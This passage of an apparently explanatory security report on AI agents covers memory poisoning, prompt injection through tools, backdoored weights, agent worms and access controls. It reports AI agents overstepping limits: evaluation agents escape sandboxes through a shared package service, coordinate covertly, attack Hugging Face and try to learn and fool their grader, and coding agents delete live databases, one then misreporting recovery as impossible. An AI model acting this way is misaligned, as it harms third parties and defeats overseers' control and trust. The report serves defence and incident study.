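This also weakens the log check that works for prompt injection. Chu describes how a document from a routine web search could corrupt an agent's memory and change its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session, with nothing unusual on either occasion. An investigator who reads only the log of the bad payment will find an agent correctly following its notes. The evidence is a note in memory that came from an outsider, and the investigator can identify it only if the harness records where each note came from.

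The main evidence for this route comes from researchers. Chu cites a technique called MINJA, in which an attacker plants memories in an agent just by sending it queries. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026, including by poisoning memory. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a security analysis of 15 academic schemes for trading with language models, also found this weakness in four code releases, which write to long-lived stores without validating what they write.

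### Tools, add-ons and their suppliers

An agent learns what a tool does from a description written by the tool's developer. A malicious developer can put instructions in that description or in the results the tool returns. The agent's own model and settings stay the same, but it receives the attacker's text whenever it loads or uses the tool, for as long as the tool stays connected. Operators can look for descriptions that have changed since they approved the tool and requests for information the tool does not need.

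Even an official tool from a well-known company can return unwanted instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer's ordinary queries to Alibaba Cloud began returning text addressed to the developer's AI agent. The text included requests for the computer's login name and public internet address, and for the agent's task, instructions and available tools. The developer supplied none of this information, and there is no evidence that anyone's agent did.

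Alibaba Cloud said it had meant the text as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and that it would no longer send such measures as prompts. For operators, the motive matters less than how the text arrived. According to The Hacker News, the developer checked the connection and found a valid security certificate for the company's own service. A certificate only shows who sent a reply, so an agent that trusted every reply from a verified supplier would have accepted this one too. However, the finding comes from one person's machine, and another user could not reproduce it.

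An attacker can also compromise the supplier and change the software before the operator installs it. This is tampering, because it alters the tool or the harness itself. The change persists through restarts until the operator removes the bad version, even if the supplier has published a clean one. The clearest sign is a release that doesn't match the supplier's public source code or has no record of an authorised build.

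### Poisoned training data and weights

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces. An attacker who can add examples to the training data, or alter the weights directly, may be able to plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Chu cites BackdoorLLM, a research benchmark that covers eight strategies for planting backdoors.

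The effect lasts for as long as the operator uses that model, even if they clear the memory and reinstall the harness. It may go unnoticed until the trigger appears, because the model can perform normally in every test that lacks the trigger. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus shows how conditional behaviour can escape notice, although it was not a case of sabotage. It looked well behaved in tests without a clear grader.

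Operators can check the weights file against a digital fingerprint from the publisher. This catches changes made after publication, but if the attacker poisoned the training data, the fingerprint will still match.

### Stolen credentials

An attacker who steals the refund agent's key to the payment service could issue refunds without going through the agent, so no limit in the harness would apply. Nothing in the agent changes, and the key works until it expires or somebody revokes it. The payment service's records would show refunds that are missing from the agent's own log, so regularly comparing the two is a good way to detect the theft. If the stolen credential belongs to a person who administers the agent, the attacker can also tamper with the agent by changing its settings.

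Agents create new places for keys to leak, because whatever enters a prompt also reaches the companies that process it. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes a test of this that the security company Dragos ran between July and November 2026. Its researchers sent widely used AI services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials. Outsiders opened the addresses and used decoy Amazon cloud credentials. Dragos reported evidence that some providers had been compromised and that some companies reselling access to models had looked at customers' prompts without authorisation.

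### Two attacks that reached released software

In July 2025 an attacker tampered with Amazon Q, a coding agent that programmers install as an editor extension. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a credential in the build system had wider permissions than it should have. The attacker used this credential to add malicious code to the extension's public source, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. The planted commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025).

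The code reached users' computers, but the attacker's syntax error kept it from running, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. AWS did not publish the number of installations. Security researchers raised the alarm on 23 July, and the company released a clean version the next day (mbgsec, *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, 2025). The quick response was useful, but it came after users had received the code.

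In the case of Cline, another coding agent, a hijacking led to tampering. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine that processed it. Cline's *Post-mortem* compares this to giving every GitHub user that ability. The agent's own permissions were limited, but a weakness in the set-up connected its job to another that held the keys for publishing new versions of Cline.

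The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Nobody at Cline acted on the report until Khan made it public on 9 February, 39 days later. Staff then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began to replace the publishing keys. When replacing one of these, they deleted the wrong key and left the exposed one active. The management page they used to check their work showed no active keys.

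On 17 February an unknown party used the surviving key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attacker's first access to a prompt injection in the title of a bug report. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The number of affected computers may differ, since one computer can download a package more than once.

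The harm was small because the attacker chose a harmless payload. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the installation did not start its background service. Staff had also replaced the keys for Cline's editor extension, so the attacker could not reach its users that way. But with the key they did have, the attacker could have delivered destructive code to everyone who downloaded the altered version.

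The order of events also shows why an operator has to consider the routes together. Cline removed the agent that was open to prompt injection before the altered release, but this didn't prevent the release because the attacker had a credential that worked without the agent. Cline now requires staff to test that old keys have stopped working.

### Spread from one agent to another

Agents increasingly read messages from other agents, so a hijacked agent can pass on the attacker's instructions. Ordinary computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, can spread very fast. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that the Morris worm of 1988 spread across the early internet within hours, and that the later Slammer worm infected most vulnerable machines within about ten minutes.

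Epidemiologists describe spread with a reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For agents, a simple version is:

**R = contacts × chance of passing on**

Suppose each hijacked agent sends messages to 20 others, and each recipient has a 10% chance of being hijacked. Each hijacked agent then hijacks two others on average, so R is 2. Starting from one agent, the expected total after five generations is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 hijacked agents.

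If each agent has eight contacts, R is 0.8, and each generation is smaller than the last on average. The expected total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or five agents. Cutting contacts by 60% turns a growing outbreak into one that dies out, even though the chance of infecting each contact is still 10%. With 20 contacts, an operator could get the same result by reducing that chance to 4%.

The length of a generation determines how much time staff have to respond. If it takes five minutes for a hijacked agent to write to its contacts and for them to read the message, an hour contains 12 generations. With R at 2, the total after an hour would be 8,191 hijacked agents, provided the network has that many to infect. An hour-long response may therefore be far too slow for a worm, even if it is fast enough for a single hijacked agent.

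These are averages, and a single outbreak can go differently. Even with 20 contacts, there is a 12% chance that the first agent passes the instructions to nobody. The formula also assumes that contacts are new and independent of each other, but in real systems they often are not. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that 12 of the 15 schemes it examined used models from the same family, GPT-4. If every contact runs the same model in the same harness, text that works on one will probably work on most of the others. An attacker who finds such text could raise the chance of passing the instructions to each contact far above 10%.

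Researchers have built several agent worms, all as demonstrations. The earliest, Morris II, spread by email between AI assistants and leaked data from each one. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a worm that starts with a single message, changes the agent's configuration so that it survives a restart, and then spreads to every new agent it encounters. Its developers tested it on a controlled testbed with five language models. They also surveyed public configurations of the software, and none had the controls needed to break this cycle turned on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examines spread through the files that agents load into their prompts, and worms that can move between different kinds of agent software. Earlier designs worked on only one kind, which limited how many agents they could reach.

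Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 hidden notes on GitHub that projects use to coordinate their own agents, for example to claim a task or hand it over. This use grew fivefold in four months. Anyone who can comment can forge such a note, and an agent that doesn't check the author may act on it. In ten projects, the notes recorded approvals or skipped checks.

An attack can spread between agents without any messages if the agents share permissions. In October 2026 researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack on a platform that Amazon's cloud customers use to run agents. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) reports that one prompt injection against a publicly accessible agent was enough to compromise every other agent on the platform in the same account and region. The default permissions let the first agent read the others' private conversations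 and change their memories. If an account had 50 such agents, the first could affect the other 49 in a single step, and R would be 49. An operator who counted only the agents that exchange messages would badly underestimate the spread.

Harm can also spread to agents that nobody has hijacked. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* gives the example of a compromised trading agent whose sales push down a price. Other agents respond to the lower price by selling too. Each does so for reasons that are correct from its own point of view, so searching these agents for malicious instructions would find nothing.

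### A threat map for an office agent

A threat map lists each way into a system, who could use it and what could follow. For example, a small firm might have an agent that reads a shared inbox, keeps notes about suppliers and pays invoices. The firm's account holds £60,000, and the harness lets the agent pay up to £5,000 per invoice without approval. An add-on extracts the text from PDF invoices.

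The firm first lists everything that can influence the agent, including text, software and keys. For each item, it writes down who could change or obtain it. It then assumes David C's worst case, in which that person can use all of the agent's tools.

| Way in | Who could use it | Worst result | How long it lasts | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email or attached invoice | Anyone who knows the address | Payments of up to £5,000 each, or private emails sent to an outsider | The current run | Unusual actions soon after the agent reads a message |
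| Memory | Anyone whose email the agent may turn into a note | A real supplier's payments go to the attacker | Until someone deletes the note | A note about bank details that came from an email |
| PDF add-on | Its developer, or someone who has compromised the developer | The agent receives false amounts or account numbers | While the firm uses that version | Differences between the original invoice and the extracted text |
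| Harness update | The supplier, or someone who has compromised it | The £5,000 limit disappears | Until the firm replaces the update | A version with no matching source code or build record |
| Model | Someone able to alter its training data or weights | The agent approves false invoices that contain a trigger | Until the firm changes the model | Possibly nowhere before the trigger appears |
| Bank credential | Anyone who steals it | Payments made without the agent | Until someone revokes it | Bank payments missing from the agent's log |

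The first two rows deserve the most attention because an attacker needs only an email address to try them. A successful prompt injection could empty the account in 12 payments of £5,000, perhaps within minutes, but the firm's staff would easily notice the burst of payments afterwards. A false note about a supplier that charges £4,000 a month would be harder to notice, because it would cause one wrong payment a month, for the expected amount and on the expected date. If the supplier complains only after two missed payments, the firm has lost £8,000, and a limit on the size or number of payments would not have prevented the loss.

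The last row shows a weakness in the £5,000 limit. The harness applies the limit only to the agent's payments, so it would not stop a thief who uses the bank credential directly. If the bank enforces no limit of its own, the thief could take the full £60,000 in one payment.

The firm should also count the other agents that its own agent can write to. If eight of its suppliers use agents to read their email, and each has a 10% chance of passing on a malicious message, R is 0.8. If the firm later connects its agent to an industry mailing list that 12 more agents read, R rises to 2. Adding addresses is enough to raise R, so the firm needs to review the map whenever it adds a connection, as well as when it changes the agent.

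## How security gaps combined in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents passed instructions to one another much as a computer worm would, but no outside attacker had written them.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a known weakness in a program and has to turn it into a working attack on a practice target. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. But the agents still had to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them a shared service, its own copy of JFrog's Artifactory, that fetched packages from the internet and stored them. Many agents used the same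 credential for the service. This setup linked the sandboxes to each other and, indirectly, to the internet.

### May: notes in a shared service

The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, an agent received a spreadsheet task on 8 May that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, and left a stray file behind. On 12 May, another agent with a missing file wrote a note in the service asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and began using the service as a message board, adding notes of their own.

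The shared credential already let the agents write to the service, so they could leave notes there without exploiting a flaw. A narrower credential might not have helped. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in July agents could post messages with only the permissions needed to install packages. Giving each run its own copy of the service would have worked better, because no other agent could then have read the notes.

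On 26 May agents reached the internet through a flaw in the service, relying partly on information from the board. At about the same time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access, but the board stayed up. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used a conference talk by OpenAI staff to date the next step to 11 June, when the company began training a new "highly persistent" model with access to the package service and the messages in it. This research model later led the attack on Hugging Face. By then the gap had given the model both a route and practice in using it while training was still forming its habits.

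### 27 June: an alert that staff judged harmless

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. The staff who investigated correctly traced the scanning to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

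This mistake is easy to make when the agents' job is to attack things, because hostile activity looks like normal work. A rule to pause any run that touches a system outside its task would have stopped the chain of events here, two weeks before the break-in, without anyone having to judge how serious the activity was.

Instead, the agents kept their administrator rights for another week, until their traffic overloaded the service on 4 July. The responders returned only after this outage.

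### 5 to 9 July: a repair that left the route open

On 5 July responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the flaw they knew about. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

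At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined began, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt service. By that afternoon, agents had a new message board that used a different feature of the service. Three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed on 6 July, so a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a route is closed.

The repair fixed particular flaws, but many untrusted agents still shared one service with its own path to the internet, the arrangement that had made those flaws dangerous. OpenAI also admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

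On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network control blocked the connection, but the agent then went through the package service instead. The package service could carry traffic past both the sandbox and the network control, so they did not act as two separate layers of protection. Supplying packages from a store with no outside connection would have closed this route, even if the service had flaws that nobody had discovered.

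### 9 to 13 July: the break-in

The agents' first base outside OpenAI was a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without requiring a login. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed in a public dataset, and posted them to the message board. Each credential let its holder upload data to Hugging Face. Revoking them before the agents found them would have made the next step harder.

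On 11 July agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets and later run the agents' commands. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes the worst escalation, which came that evening. One stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights over several groups of servers at once, because a shared connector had far more authority than it needed. Least privilege on that connector would have confined the agents to a smaller part of the company's systems, though it would not have kept them out.

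In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The count starts before the break-in because it includes preparations at the outside base. It is a minimum, since it covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover. The pace was uneven, and by noze's breakdown 7,677 of the actions (44%) fell on Saturday 11 July, an average of more than five a minute.

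Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but the alerts had too low a priority and nobody connected them in time. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems, according to a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Staff cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The attack had already slowed by then, though the defenders' actions may not have been the cause. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why.

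OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. The agents also gained the ability to change source code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in what it had released. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against relying too heavily on such findings, because logs without signs of bulk copying do not prove that no data was taken.

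### 16 to 20 July: finding out whose agents they were

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. This intrusion by agents inside the company was separate from the attack on Hugging Face and had played no part in it. Staff began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

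While clearing up, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the July attack, which led OpenAI to realise on 20 July that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation, so sharing such addresses on 16 July might have established the link several days earlier.

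The time to stop depends on which event starts the clock.

| Starting point | Time until OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July |
|---|---|
| An internal team sees forbidden internet access, about 26 May | About 54 days |
| Staff investigate the scanning alert, 27 June | 22 days |
| An agent reaches the internet through the rebuilt service, 8 July | Nearly 12 days |
| Hugging Face's servers first disclose secrets, 11 July | 8½ days |

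The first two periods include the short pause in early July. In both, OpenAI had already detected the behaviour, so most of the delay came from not acting on it. The last two periods were failures of detection. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the evaluation.

### Why the agents went looking

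Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) across many attempts, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

An unsolved task may still be possible. However, Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's developers that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the intended weakness. That is more than the share that no model has solved, possibly because some of the "correct" answers came from cheating. Either way, OpenAI had launched a large number of agents on tasks they could not finish by the permitted route.

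OpenAI also gave some of the agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy, and agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the message board.

Training had also rewarded the habit. In one practice task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed part of a training run that contributed to the research model and found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure became more common as the run went on. More serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. These findings fit the pattern in Anthropic's experiment with Hacker-Opus, but they are weaker evidence because OpenAI had no comparison model trained on repaired tasks.

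### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that had communicated on the main message board and about 700 that later joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public.

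Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever found the shared board. Of 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack, more than 90% took part in it. The board gave each of them hundreds of contacts at once.

Wijk and colleagues also argue that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked, so that they could deceive it. Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. But within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They worried that the grader would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained in the wrong way. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents'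 records.

As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its answer, although the agents thought it might. They could have submitted their answers and received full marks, so they did not need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat.

These findings have several limits. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the security controls worked or whether the remedies are adequate. The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI selected and supplied. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, though the investigators say the report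 discloses any redaction important to their conclusions.

The investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and caught these agents making errors. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified, although the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, because the investigators could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them, but the classifications of motive deserve less confidence.

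### What OpenAI stopped, rebuilt and changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. Its responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. The company later removed the package service from that research environment.

Stopping the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still running, which the shutdown had missed. OpenAI also halted training of the research model and of models derived from it, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had paused some training of its latest models.

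The lasting changes are meant to make the layers independent. High-risk agents now run inside virtual machines, with one set of network restrictions at the sandbox and another around the whole cluster. OpenAI is isolating or replacing the services that the agents share. It is also extending automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning to training and evaluation. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it.

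Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses in its data processing, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. It also changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The commercial AI models its investigators first tried refused to analyse the attack code, so they finished the work with an openly available model on their own machines. The company advises others to have such a model ready.

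OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Even if staff had taken the full 30 minutes to decide, they would have had more than 23 hours left. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating.

This kind of estimate can show that the records contained warning signs and that the monitor detects them, but not how the monitor would handle an incident unlike the one its developers had just studied. It also leaves out false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, 20,000 runs would produce 20 false alarms, and staff who had dismissed several might dismiss the real one too. The estimate also can't establish that staff would have acted on an alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff who understood what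 the agents were doing let them continue. The new pausing rule may therefore matter more than the new monitor.

### A security failure or a failure of model behaviour?

One view is that OpenAI skipped basic security and nothing "went rogue", because the company had told agents to attack software, removed their filters and given them a way out. noze takes a similar view of events inside Hugging Face, where the most damaging steps relied on ordinary mistakes such as the connector with too much authority. Dubach also finds explanations based on the model alone weak, because they leave out the security, tools and permissions around it.

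The security view explains the scale of the incident very well. In early May, an agent with the same kind of blocked task tried to get out and failed, leaving only a stray file. By July, agents behaving similarly had reached another company's servers, and much of the difference came from what the agents could reach. The security view also explains the delays, since nothing about the model made staff continue the evaluation on 27 June.

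It is less convincing when it calls the failures "basic". Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Installing every available update would not have protected the company from flaws that JFrog did not yet know about. Sharing one service among untrusted agents and continuing after the alert were basic errors, but the agents also did difficult and original work to get past existing controls.

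The opposing view is that the models knowingly exceeded their scope. The instructions limited each agent to using the specified weakness against its target, and Wijk and colleagues found agents acknowledging this limit in their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

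The evidence that the agents knew their behaviour was unintended is good but incomplete. The check for this covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, and Anthropic had to retract strong claims about Claude's beliefs that it had based on Claude's own statements. The agents' statements here are harder to dismiss because they count against the agents. Restraint was also possible, since one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data.

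In OpenAI's later preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its original level when a model ran with the harness and standing instructions that customers get. If security gaps alone had caused the behaviour, changing the model's instructions should have made little difference. The result doesn't support blaming the model alone either, because OpenAI chose the harness and the instructions. OpenAI had also trained the research model in an environment where the message board and the internet route were already open, so the security gap was one of the causes of the behaviour.

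OpenAI is responsible on either view, because it trained the models, launched them and built their containment. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged the company under the US computer crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company.

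The choice between the two views matters most when an operator decides whether it is safe to resume. If the problem is only a flaw in a service, staff can fix it and restart, as OpenAI did on 7 July. If the agents are also looking for a way out, they may search for another route once one is closed. The operator then also has to change the task, the instructions or the model, and assume that the repaired service still has undiscovered flaws.

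## Limiting what the system may do and reach

An operator can limit how much damage an agent can do, even though nobody can find every flaw in advance or predict everything the agent will try when its task fails. To do this, the operator lists the agent's possible actions, sorts them by how easily staff could undo them and how much they could affect, and gives each task its own short-lived credential. The operator then removes any other credentials the agent could find and enforces the limits in software outside the model. In April 2026, a small company called PocketOS lost its live database through gaps at several of these steps.

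### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April, Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

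The agent needed permission to do this, so it looked for credentials and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full access to everything in the account. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so the request deleted both in nine seconds.

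The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane's account dates from that weekend, before the data was restored. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that Railway had restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive making contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway had kept separate "disaster backups" off-site. According to Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the deletion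 had made the backups look unavailable on screen. The lasting harm was therefore more than 30 hours of disruption, most of it spent finding out whether a copy existed.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's authority could be limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that this option was not obvious when creating one. They may both be partly right, because those limits restrict where a token works, and Crane also wanted to restrict what it could do.

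Railway already knew that customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their minds, while a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. An employee explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway support thread about a volume that another customer had lost on 13 April. The company had built software for delayed deletion, but code that Abdelwahab published in a separate post deletes a volume immediately if the delay setting is off or if certain details are missing from the request. It would be safer to delay deletion when those details are missing.

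### Why a written instruction is not an access control

With an access control, a separate program checks a request and can refuse it. A payment service that caps refunds at £200 rejects a refund of £300, whoever asks and whatever the reason. An instruction is text that the model reads with the rest of its input. The model usually follows it, but if it doesn't, the instruction can't block the action.

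PocketOS had a written rule, which the agent later quoted, prohibiting "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. The deletion was not a command in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover it. The agent still listed the rule among those it had broken, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model can produce such a confession from patterns in text without understanding what it did. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but it shows that the rule was in the agent's input and did not prevent the deletion.

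More emphatic instructions failed in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit. SaaStr reports that Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters during a freeze on changes, but the agent still deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025).

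Replit used one database for both development and live data, so its agent did not have to search for a token to reach the live data. A narrower credential would have been hard to design because the agent needed access to the database it destroyed for its normal work. Replit now gives each published app a production database separate from the one its developers use. The company also announced a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans, although SaaStr doubts that this enforces a freeze.

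Instructions are still worth writing because they can lead an agent to make fewer attempts, as Opus 4.7's response to the operator's note showed, and fewer attempts give the controls fewer chances to fail. But a control can enforce only the permissions it is configured with. At PocketOS, Railway's access control found that the token had full authority, so the request went through.

### Listing and sorting the actions

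The list should start from what the agent's credentials permit, because they usually permit much more than the task description mentions. The PocketOS token's task was to "add and remove domains", but its permissions also included "delete any volume". Comparing the two would have exposed the problem before any agent ran.

For each action, the operator then works out whether staff could undo it and how much it could affect at once. A software company might sort its coding agent's actions like this:

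| Action | Can staff undo it? | What it could affect | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code on a separate branch | Yes, from the version history | One project | Allow |
| Add a web domain | Yes, within minutes | One site | Allow for tasks that need it |
| Delete a test volume | During a waiting period | Test data | Allow, with a delay |
| Email every customer | No | All customers | Ask a person |
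| Delete a live volume | Only from a backup | All customers | Forbid |

An action can look reversible when it isn't. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym's rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. Gym staff might have been able to, but only until someone else took the place. The operator therefore has to ask who can undo an action and for how long.

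Small reversible actions also add up. If it takes two minutes to correct one wrongly edited order, correcting 900 takes 30 hours. A limit on edits per hour keeps the total within what staff could repair.

Some actions are dangerous only in combination, such as reading customer records and then emailing an outsider. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a system that checks each action against the session's history before it runs. The system always blocks certain actions, such as dropping a production database. It can also block an ordinary action that doesn't fit the user's request, or allow a normally blocked one that the user clearly asked for, such as deleting test data. If the context is unclear, it suspends the action until the uncertainty is resolved.

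This is a specification, so it doesn't show how well such a system would perform. The forbidden group is the easiest to enforce because it needs no judgement. The others require software to infer what the user wanted, and it can be wrong too. An operator should therefore put the worst actions in the forbidden group, even if a person must occasionally do one by hand.

### A separate credential for each task

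A good credential specifies the permitted operations, what they apply to and when it expires. For its domain work, PocketOS could have used a token that allowed adding and removing domains in one project for 15 minutes. If the company changes domains twice a month, such tokens would be valid for a total of half an hour a month, compared with about 720 hours for a permanent one. If an agent finds an old copy, it will nearly always have expired.

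Separate credentials also make it easier to investigate an incident and to stop a single agent. If five agents share a key, the service's records cannot show which of them used it, and revoking the key stops all five.

The service should check permission at every request. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns about systems that check only when the agent starts. In one of its scenarios, an attacker compromises a component of an agent that answers customer support tickets. The agent keeps relying on the permission decisions made at startup, and the attacker uses it to reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

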